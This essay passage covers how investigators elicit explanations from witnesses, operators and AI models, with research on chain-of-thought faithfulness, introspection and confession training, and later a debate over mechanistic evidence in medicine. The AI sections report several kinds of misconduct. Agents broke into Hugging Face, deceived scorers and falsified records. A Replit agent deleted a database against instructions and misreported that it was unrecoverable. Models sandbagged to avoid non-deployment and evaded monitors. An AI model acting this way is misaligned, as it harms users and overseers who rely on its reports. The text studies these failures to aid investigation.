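The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the *cognitive interview* in the 1980s for police interviews with witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to recall the surroundings and their state of mind at the time, and to report every detail, however trivial. The witness then recounts the events in a different order and from another person's viewpoint.

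In *Eyewitness Memory Enhancement in the Police Interview*, Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues (1985) showed students films of violent crimes and had law-enforcement officers interview them about two days later. Students recalled an average of 41.2 correct details and made 7.3 errors in a cognitive interview, compared with 29.4 correct details and 6.1 errors in an ordinary one. The cognitive interview therefore gave officers more correct details, but each detail was not much more likely to be correct (about 85%, compared with 83%). *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) pooled later experiments and also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

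Accident investigators also need to know how an operator understood the situation. *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes a technique for this, based partly on interviews with fire commanders. The operator first describes what happened without interruption. He and the interviewer then build a timeline and mark the points where he could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what he noticed, what he was trying to achieve, what he expected next and which other options he considered. Finally, she asks what he would have done if some feature of the situation had been different.

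The effect of this method on recall is harder to measure. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used it with nurses caring for premature babies, the nurses described signs of infection that the medical literature of the time did not mention. These descriptions were useful, but the researchers had no record of what each nurse had noticed at the bedside, so they could not count correct and false memories as Geiselman and Fisher had done.

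### What people get wrong about themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

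Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In several of their comparisons, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave, so the participants' explanations may have contained no private information. The experiments don't establish how often people are wrong about important decisions, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they were paying attention to and what they planned to do. An investigator can therefore rely more on a helmsman's account of which order he heard than on his explanation of why he turned the wrong way.

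People can misremember even their own choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, an effect called *choice blindness*. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. If an investigator gives an operator a mistaken account of the operator's own actions, the operator may likewise sincerely explain something he didn't do.

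The wording of a question can also change what a witness remembers. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed students films of car accidents. Students who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other estimated 40.5 miles per hour on average, while those whose question used "hit" estimated 34.0. In another experiment, the researchers asked students a week later whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" remembered some, against 7 of the 50 who had read "hit". An operator's account is therefore most useful if the investigator obtains it early, starts with open questions and records the interview. Operators may also judge their own decisions by how badly things turned out, as the anaesthesiologists did when they rated other doctors' care.

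### Comparing a statement with a recording

On 12 May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia and eight people died. The train's recorder showed that the driver had accelerated to 106 miles per hour as he entered a curve with a limit of 50. He remembered little of the last minutes, but he did remember radio messages about something hitting a nearby train, and recordings confirmed the messages.

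The US National Transportation Safety Board compared his phone records with the train's data and found no sign that he had been using his phone. It concluded that he had lost track of where he was, "likely" because he was preoccupied with the other train's emergency. The recordings established what he did and confirmed that there was an emergency that could have distracted him, but they couldn't show what he was thinking about when he accelerated. The board based its explanation on his statement, the radio recording and the lack of a better alternative, which is presumably why it included the word "likely".

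### The reasoning a model writes before it acts

Investigators of an AI failure can draw on three kinds of statement from models. Many models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Anyone can also question the model afterwards. Finally, researchers can alter a model's internal activity, ask the model to describe itself, and check whether the description changes to match.

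A model's written reasoning is text that the model produces, and it may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a recording of thought. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint very probably caused the change, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. The experimenters therefore know one cause of the answer without knowing the mechanism.

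When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed the hint. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

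Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

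These percentages depend on the classification method. In earlier work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints about agreeing with the user, kappa between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress in the answer what they recognised in the reasoning, although a final answer may just have less room for it. Either way, an investigator who keeps only the final answers loses most of the acknowledgements.

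The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something other than the arguments seems to have produced the two answers. Models that reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

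Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning is less *monitorable* than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is less likely to contain evidence of misbehavior when the model misbehaves. Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning.

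OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. According to the model's safety documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's standard evaluations also showed a decrease. The same overview reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning reveals less.

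### Inferring a motive from a thousand transcripts

AI agents' written reasoning was the main evidence in an investigation of a large incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks communicated with each other without permission, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how their tasks' automatic scorer worked, and less interested in stealing the answers.

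To find out why agents joined in, the investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of the 100 agents that did so in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. At least 86 agents must have had both labels (97 + 89 − 100), so the labels alone hardly separate the two motives. The model also judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the labels in detail.

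The investigation had other weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did the labelling, had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, although the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. They could not question the model behind most of the agents because OpenAI had taken it out of use.

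The agents' conduct independently supports the conclusion. Many had been trying to deceive the scorer for days before the break-in, and many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, so searching for solutions would have seemed futile. But METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting. The evidence therefore supports a general claim about what most agents were looking for better than it supports a claim about any one agent's motive.

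The agents' reasoning was more informative about what they expected. They expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, and they put much of their effort into getting around this check. OpenAI had not used such a check. Someone who saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they were hiding from human supervisors, but METR found only rare and weak evidence of that. Accident investigators hope to learn about mistaken expectations like this from operators, and a log of actions seldom reveals them.

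### Asking the model afterwards

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted a live database although he had told it to make no further changes. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had deleted the database and had "panicked" on seeing empty results. It also told him that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and was able to restore it.

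The agent's account included three claims that need different checks: that it had deleted the data, that the data could not be recovered, and that it had panicked. The system's records could confirm the deletion. Attempting a recovery showed that the second claim was false, and Lemkin might have given up his data if he had believed it. No record of commands could confirm or refute the claim about panic. People who delete things by mistake often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing could produce that explanation whatever had led to the deletion.

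A model that answers questions about an earlier action usually has only the transcript to go on, and may be inferring its reasons from the text as any other reader would. Nisbett and Wilson thought their participants explained their own behavior in much the same way. But if the same model reads the same text, it recomputes the internal activity that accompanied the text the first time. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model could in principle draw on this activity, including parts that never appeared in its written reasoning. They had not yet tested whether that makes its account more accurate, and suggest comparing a model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's. Any investigation can use a similar control by asking an unrelated model to explain the transcript. If it gives the same explanation, the first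 model's account adds nothing a reader could not have guessed.

Models are easier to test than human witnesses because an investigator can return to the same saved state and put her question to fifty copies, each unaffected by fatigue or the other questions. She can use neutral wording with half of them and a leading question with the rest, and measure how far the wording shifts the answers. Loftus and Palmer, by contrast, needed different people for each version of their question. But if 48 of the 50 copies give the same reason, she has learned only that the answer is stable. The copies have the same training, so they can all make the same wrong guess, much as repeated studies of one design can share a bias.

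### Planting a thought and asking about it

To find out whether a model's reports depend on its internal states at all, researchers need cases where they know the true state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created such cases by *concept injection*. He recorded the model's internal activity when a prompt mentioned a word such as "bread", subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that someone might inject a thought this way, and asked whether it noticed one.

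Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, it reported no injected thoughts. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

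With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. In this setting, a correct report is therefore fairly strong evidence that somebody has planted a thought, because it multiplies the odds by about 7 or more (0.20 ÷ 0.03). A failure to report one is very weak evidence against this, since it multiplies the odds by only about 0.8.

The wording of the question matters here too. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% with one. A "yes" therefore only about doubles the odds that a concept was injected, and just 2 of the 50 answers with an injection hinted at the concept. Even the successful reports included details, such as how the thought felt, that nobody could check and that the model may have made up.

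Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one on choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intended. The model's answer must therefore depend partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. But the model claimed to have intended a word that the experimenter had chosen, so a report can depend on an internal state and still mislead an investigator about where the act came from.

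*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models with public weights. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Google's Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought about 42% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. After that training, and at a low injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injected thoughts and gave no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The model had apparently failed to report some injected thoughts because it had learned to deny having thoughts. When a model says that it noticed nothing unusual, the answer may reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

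### Training models to admit faults

Developers have begun to train models to report their own failures more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second text, the *confession*, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

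In one example, a model was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even though the counts were wrong, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases (4.4 ÷ 20), and 55% if it misbehaved in only 8%. A summary of the research, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests.

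OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate deception, but less helpful for explaining accidents, because a model can't confess an error it hasn't recognised, just as an operator can't report having misread a display without noticing.

A model can also admit an act without explaining it. In one test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Complete confessions became less common on this test after training. Barak and colleagues read the cases and found that in most of them the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. They also caution that a confession covers the questions included in its format,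 whereas written reasoning can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. In their experiments, a monitor given confessions was often worse at detecting the influence of hints and biases than a monitor given the written reasoning.

Agents can also be trained to report misbehavior while they are still working on a task. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught models to trigger an alert whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%. An alert shows an investigator where to look in a long transcript, but it doesn't explain why the agent misbehaved.

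*Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses causes inside the model more directly. The researchers trained many copies of a model, each with a different known habit, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own habit, and tested it on copies left out of its training. Because the researchers had installed the habits, they could check whether each description was right, which nobody can do for the reasons an agent gives after a real incident.

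### Lead, corroboration or evidence of a cause

Suppose the AI agent that deleted customers' files explains, when asked, that it took them for clutter. This explanation takes almost no effort to get, and investigators can use it as a lead by checking how the files were named and how the instructions describe clutter. They can use an operator's explanation that a display was confusing in the same way. Either explanation may be wrong about the reason for the error and still point to a condition worth examining.

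An explanation of an error corroborates other evidence if it agrees with that evidence and could not simply have been copied from it. If an agent's reasoning before a deletion called the files clutter, and the logs show that it deleted old files and spared recent ones, then the reasoning and the conduct support each other. An explanation that the agent gives after reading its own reasoning is not independent evidence, because it may only repeat that reasoning. Statements about what an operator or model believed to be true deserve the most weight, since people report what they noticed more reliably than why they acted, and these statements can often be checked against conduct.

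An operator's or model's statement about an error is evidence of the cause only to the extent that somebody has tested it. Investigators can test it directly by changing the condition it names and seeing whether failures become less frequent. Otherwise, they need to know how often this kind of statement is right in cases where the truth is known, as in the experiments with hints and planted thoughts.

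The same figures show that an agent's silence about a possible cause may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the new instructions did or did not cause a deletion, and the agent's reasoning never mentions them. If the model acknowledges real influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and never mentions false ones, the probability that the instructions were the cause falls only from 50% to 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). If the model acknowledged real influences 90% of the time, the probability would fall to about 9%. Both rates come from multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how well they apply to an agent that has been working on a customer's files for hours.

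## Whether evidence of mechanism is also required

Comparing rates, restarting a drug and questioning an operator can all help identify a cause without explaining how it produced its effect. Hill thought a plausible biological explanation was helpful but not necessary. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter rule, now called the *Russo-Williamson thesis*. Under this thesis, as Darby and Williamson state it in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, establishing that C causes E in the health sciences normally requires evidence that C makes a difference to E and evidence of a mechanism that links them.

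Evidence that C makes a difference usually comes from comparing exposed with unexposed people or times. If the thesis is right, a large, careful comparison may justify restricting a drug, but it can't by itself establish that the drug is harmful.

### Knowing that a mechanism exists and knowing what it is

The thesis can be more or less demanding, depending on how its terms are defined. Wilde (2024) sets out Williamson's current definitions in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*. A claim is *established* once it is secure enough to use as evidence when judging other claims. C makes a difference to E if the two are correlated in a specified population after researchers control for possible confounders. A mechanism can be a system of interacting parts, such as the heart, or a process that connects one event to another. The word "normally" allows for unusual cases in which a cause seems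 to have no correlation with its effect or no mechanism linking them.

Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is still ambiguous. "Mechanistic evidence" could mean a certain type of evidence, such as laboratory work, or evidence of any type about a mechanism. The thesis also does not specify which mechanism investigators need evidence of, or how much evidence is enough. Illari defends two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones.

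The thesis is more plausible on a weaker reading, which requires only good reason to think that some mechanism exists, than on one that requires knowledge of the mechanism's details. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, as Howick (2011) points out in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. If the thesis requires the details, then nobody had established during that century that aspirin relieves pain, which is hard to believe. The weaker reading avoids this conclusion, because people who took aspirin and felt better had good reason to think that some mechanism existed. It also allows for general anaesthesia, whose mechanism was still poorly understood when Howick wrote, and deep brain stimulation, which suppresses tremors in people with advanced Parkinson's disease for reasons that researchers had not established.

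### Why comparisons might not be enough

One argument for the thesis is that correlations can come from chance, bias or confounding, and knowledge of mechanisms can help rule out a causal explanation. For example, there may be more storks in regions with high birth rates, but knowing how humans reproduce is enough to reject the idea that storks bring babies, without measuring any confounders.

Evidence of mechanism has the opposite weakness, because a real mechanism may not change how often the effect occurs overall. A standard example in philosophy is the contraceptive pill, which can cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which can cause them too. Suppose the pill causes 5 clots a year among 10,000 women. Without it, 2,500 of them would become pregnant, and at a rate of 20 clots per 10,000 pregnancies, they would also have 5 clots. Women on the pill would then have no more clots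 than women off it. A biologist who had correctly worked out how the pill promotes clotting would expect an increase, and would have to compare the two groups to discover that there was none.

This is a good argument for collecting both kinds of evidence when possible. It doesn't establish that both are necessary. As Wilde notes, it shows that a correlation is insufficient, but something other than a mechanism might supply what is missing. Researchers can randomise, for instance, or look for an outcome that the exposure could not have affected. In the early studies of hormone therapy, women who did not take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Hormones can't protect anyone from murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, and Howick treats this as a reason to trust the later randomised trial. (Even here, the reasoning uses some knowledge of mechanisms, since the researchers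 have to know that hormones couldn't prevent a murder.)

Russo and Williamson's other argument concerns how doctors use causal claims. A doctor who says that smoking causes lung cancer can predict that fewer people will get cancer if fewer smoke, which requires a correlation. She can also explain why a particular smoker fell ill, and they hold that such an explanation has to refer to a real mechanism. They conclude that a causal claim implies that a mechanism exists, so nobody can establish the claim without establishing that there is one.

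The philosopher Alex Broadbent objects that investigators can infer a cause without first identifying its mechanism, even if every cause has one. Proof that a letter written in London on Monday was in Paris on Tuesday is also proof that something carried it there, even if nobody knows whether it went by train.

Wilde uses this distinction to propose a compromise. To establish a causal claim, investigators need evidence that makes a mechanism plausible. Once they have established the claim, it follows that a mechanism exists. Wilde presents this as one possible solution rather than a proof, and concedes that the second part gives investigators little guidance because it applies only after they have established the claim. So in practice, the dispute is about what makes a mechanism plausible enough.

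### Childbed fever, cholera and smoking

Both sides appeal to the same historical cases. In Vienna in 1846, about 11% of mothers died in a maternity ward run by doctors, most of them from childbed fever, compared with about 3% in a ward run by midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands after autopsies. He had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution from 1847, and by 1848 deaths in both wards were a little over 1%. Many of his colleagues still rejected his explanation. Germ theory, which could have explained why washing worked, came later.

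Russo and Williamson take this to show that the causal claim wasn't established until the mechanism was. Broadbent thinks Semmelweis had established that washing prevents the fever well before anyone discovered the mechanism. Howick adds that many mothers and babies would have lived if doctors had acted on the comparison. His point exposes a weakness in the historical argument, since the doctors' refusal to believe Semmelweis doesn't show that they were right to demand more evidence.

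John Snow also had a mechanism in mind. Cholera begins in the gut, so he reasoned that people must swallow its cause, which then multiplies inside them and passes into the water with their sewage. He was broadly right but couldn't confirm it. His opponents thought foul air spread the disease, and most doctors in 1854 found that at least as plausible.

That is awkward for the philosopher Donald Gillies's weaker version of the thesis, which requires an established correlation but only a plausible mechanism. Gillies calls a mechanism plausible if general background knowledge supports it, even when nobody has tested it specifically. This is stricter than asking for a good story, but it can favour the wrong explanation when the background knowledge is wrong, as it might have done in Snow's time.

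Gillies's version fits smoking and lung cancer much better. He argues that Richard Doll and Richard Peto were justified in claiming in 1976 to have established that smoking causes lung cancer, although the mechanism was only plausible. It was plausible because smoke contains many chemicals, some were likely to reach the lungs, and experiments had shown that certain chemicals can start tumours.

Wilde thinks the claim was established even earlier. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether something else might cause both smoking and cancer, and concluded that smoking was a cause "in the ordinary sense". It suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. A defender of the strict thesis could call these measures precautions, which don't require an established cause. Wilde replies that needless measures would have wasted money and damaged public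 trust, so the measures would have been inappropriate without an established cause. His reply is stronger for restrictions than for an education campaign, which does little harm if it turns out to be mistaken.

Gillies has also examined smoking and heart disease. The association was much weaker than the one between smoking and lung cancer, so differences in diet, exercise and drinking might together have explained most of it. Evidence of a mechanism, that smoke damages arteries and makes blood clot more easily, therefore helped more than it had for lung cancer. The fall in risk among people who gave up smoking also helped, though this is evidence that smoking affects the risk rather than evidence of how it does so.

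### Whether a good trial is enough

Howick thinks that well-controlled comparisons are often sufficient on their own. He distinguishes mechanisms from *mechanistic reasoning*, which uses knowledge of the relevant mechanisms to infer, step by step, that a treatment will help or harm patients. He counts only the reasoning as evidence. An accurate description of how the liver breaks down a drug does not by itself support any conclusion about whether patients on the drug will live longer.

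He then considers whether mechanistic reasoning might at least be necessary for claims that seem absurd. In July 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been hospital patients between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and had someone pray for one group's recovery. The patients in that group had spent less time in hospital (p = 0.01) and had shorter fevers (p = 0.04) than the other group. Nobody knows of any mechanism by which a prayer could shorten a fever that ended years earlier, so mechanistic reasoning seems necessary to judge this claim.

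Howick replies that the trial is unconvincing even without considering mechanisms. Mortality was similar in the two groups, it was unclear whether the researcher had chosen the other outcomes in advance, and the median hospital stays differed by only one day. If prayer worked backwards in time, unbiased trials would find the effect consistently. He accepts that readers may also weigh what they know about mechanisms against the trial. Bayes' theorem shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader puts the odds that prayer can change the past at one to a million, and the trial's result is 100 times as likely if it can as if it can't. After the trial, the odds are still only one to 10,000. Without that background knowledge, she might need several more trials before she could dismiss the claim.

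Williamson objected in a letter to Howick that they were talking at cross-purposes. He said the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism links cause and effect, and that a randomised trial can provide it. Howick doesn't see how a trial could do this, except by the circular argument that the treatment worked and so there must have been a mechanism.

The accusation of circularity seems too strong. If a trial rules out chance, bias and confounding, the best explanation of its result is that the treatment had an effect, and that effect presumably came about through some mechanism. But if one good trial can supply both kinds of evidence, as Williamson replies, the thesis gives a doctor who has such a trial no reason to look for anything else. It then matters in practice mainly when the comparison is weak or the proposed cause conflicts with well-tested knowledge.

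### CAST and the limits of mechanistic reasoning

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the first step of the reasoning, that the drugs suppress the beats, held for everyone in the trial.

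The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final results, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the death rate by about 2.4, causing roughly 48 extra deaths per thousand patients.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
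|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the excess deaths came from the rhythm disturbances that the drugs were meant to prevent. Fainting, chest pain and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching her own patients for milder signs of trouble would have had little warning. When the researchers published these results, they still did not know how the drugs killed people. They had established the harm even though there was a plausible mechanism by which the drugs would prevent deaths.

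Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people each year than died in action during the whole Vietnam War. He gives two reasons why mechanistic reasoning goes wrong so often. First, biochemical mechanisms are hard to identify completely. One published chart of metabolism has 49 explanatory notes, including one that the order of two steps is still unknown. Second, mechanisms can respond unpredictably to treatment. Researchers have listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

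A chain of reasoning also becomes less certain with each uncertain step. If a prediction depends on five independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59% (0.9^5). Even if they are all right, a different mechanism could still cause harm.

Howick nevertheless thinks mechanistic reasoning is sometimes enough on its own. He requires the investigator to know the whole chain from treatment to outcome, including how each part responds to the treatment, and to allow for the steps being complicated and only probable. His example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland, that presses on the windpipe. Doctors already knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and that a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients breathed better. Howick wonders whether that trial was ethically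 justified. His example is persuasive, partly because comparative studies had already tested whether radiotherapy shrinks goitres and whether it is safe. Only the last step, from a smaller goitre to better airflow, rested on mechanism alone.

### How assessors combine the two kinds of evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, decides which chemicals, occupations and habits can cause cancer. Under its current rules (IARC, 2019), reviewers assess mechanistic evidence separately from studies of cancer in people and in animals. As part of the mechanistic assessment, they look for ten *key characteristics* that known human carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system.

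IARC can put an agent in its highest category, "carcinogenic to humans", on sufficient evidence from studies of people, even if nobody knows the mechanism. When the human studies are inconclusive, an agent can still reach that category if it clearly causes cancer in animals and there is strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people. Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. IARC says the role of this evidence has grown since 1991, but does not treat it as a general requirement.

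A group of researchers inspired by the Russo-Williamson thesis would go further and have assessors grade the evidence for a correlation and the evidence for a mechanism separately and explicitly, treating both as equally important. On the strict thesis, a causal claim can be no better established than the weaker of the two. The group's programme is called EBM+, after evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks treatments mainly by the results of clinical studies.

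E-Synthesis, a Bayesian method for assessing suspected drug harms, instead treats a mechanism as one sign of causation alongside others such as a dose-response relationship, and strong evidence of one sign can make up for weak evidence of another. The WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo scale differ in much the same way. In E-Synthesis, evidence of mechanism adds less when other evidence has already made causation likely. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a drug causes a certain harm, and a modest study multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the chance to 50%. Evidence of mechanism that multiplies the odds by another 3 raises it to 75%. If an excellent study had instead multiplied the odds by 180, the chance would already be 95%, and the same evidence of mechanism would raise it only to 98%.

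This seems closer to what happened in the historical cases. Mechanism mattered less for lung cancer, where the comparison was overwhelming, than for heart disease, where it was weaker. Like all Bayesian methods, the model has the drawback that somebody has to supply the figures.

In drug safety, some researchers think that mechanism should count for more than correlation. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre funded the development of Dx3, a checklist published in 2022 for assessing one or a few case reports. It rests on the idea that a drug harms someone through a *disposition*, a property that can remain hidden until the drug meets the right conditions. Salt, for instance, has a disposition to dissolve even while it is dry. The assessor asks three questions:

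1. Does the drug have a disposition to cause this event?
2. Was the patient already vulnerable to it?
3. Could the drug and this patient together have produced it?

She grades the evidence on each question as strong, good or moderate, and explains her reasoning instead of choosing a single word such as "probable". For the question about the drug, a plausible mechanism counts as strong evidence, statistical evidence that suggests causation as good, and correlation alone as moderate.

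One case used to illustrate the checklist shows its appeal. A thirteen-year-old boy took a single dose of ivermectin to prevent scabies. Two and a half hours later his consciousness was impaired, and he fell into a coma, but he recovered within 48 hours. Millions of people take ivermectin without such a reaction, so comparing rates would hardly have helped, and giving him the drug again would have been reckless. But he had mutations that disabled the ABCB1 gene, which normally helps keep ivermectin out of the brain. That explains how the drug could have harmed him when nearly everyone else tolerates it.

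The checklist is also right that a patient's vulnerability doesn't rule out the drug as a cause. Under the WHO-UMC system, a disease that could also explain the event usually limits the grade to Possible, although the drug may have triggered the illness in a vulnerable patient.

Its ranking of evidence about the drug is harder to accept. Before CAST, doctors had a plausible mechanism by which encainide would save lives, and it was wrong. Plausible mechanisms of harm are not obviously more reliable than plausible mechanisms of benefit. In the ivermectin case, the evidence was strong because researchers had found the defect in the boy's own genes, rather than only proposing how the drug might act.

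### Carrying a claim to new people and doses

Once a harm is established, knowing the mechanism can help predict who else is at risk. A study shows what happened to the people in it, at the doses they received. The boy's case gives doctors reason to expect the same reaction in anyone with two disabled copies of the gene, even if no study ever includes enough of them to compare.

Mechanism can also show how a risk changes with the dose. Paracetamol damages the liver in an overdose because the body turns some of it into a poisonous by-product. At normal doses, glutathione in the liver neutralises the by-product, and the damage begins when the glutathione runs out. This suggests that harm begins at a threshold dose, rather than rising in proportion to the dose as someone might assume if they knew only that large overdoses destroy the liver. It also suggests that the threshold is lower for people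 who start with little glutathione.

Evidence of mechanism can also extend a causal claim to different exposures. Doctors knew that soot caused scrotal cancer in chimney sweeps long before anyone identified benzo[a]pyrene as one of the chemicals responsible. That discovery gave them a reason to suspect other sources of benzo[a]pyrene, a kind of guide that owners of other nickel refineries lacked.

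These predictions are less secure than the original finding. Howick and Aronson point out that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete and may not apply outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. They conclude that once investigators have dealt with these problems, such knowledge can make it easier to apply results to new people, but that nothing can remove the difficulty entirely.

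Hormone therapy after the menopause shows how tempting such predictions are. After the randomised trial, some researchers suggested that hormones protect the hearts of women who start taking them in their fifties, but not those of older women. This *timing hypothesis* would reconcile the trial with the earlier studies and with what biologists knew about oestrogen. Howick notes that many people question it. The earlier mechanism had seemed convincing too, so the hypothesis needs to be tested in younger women.

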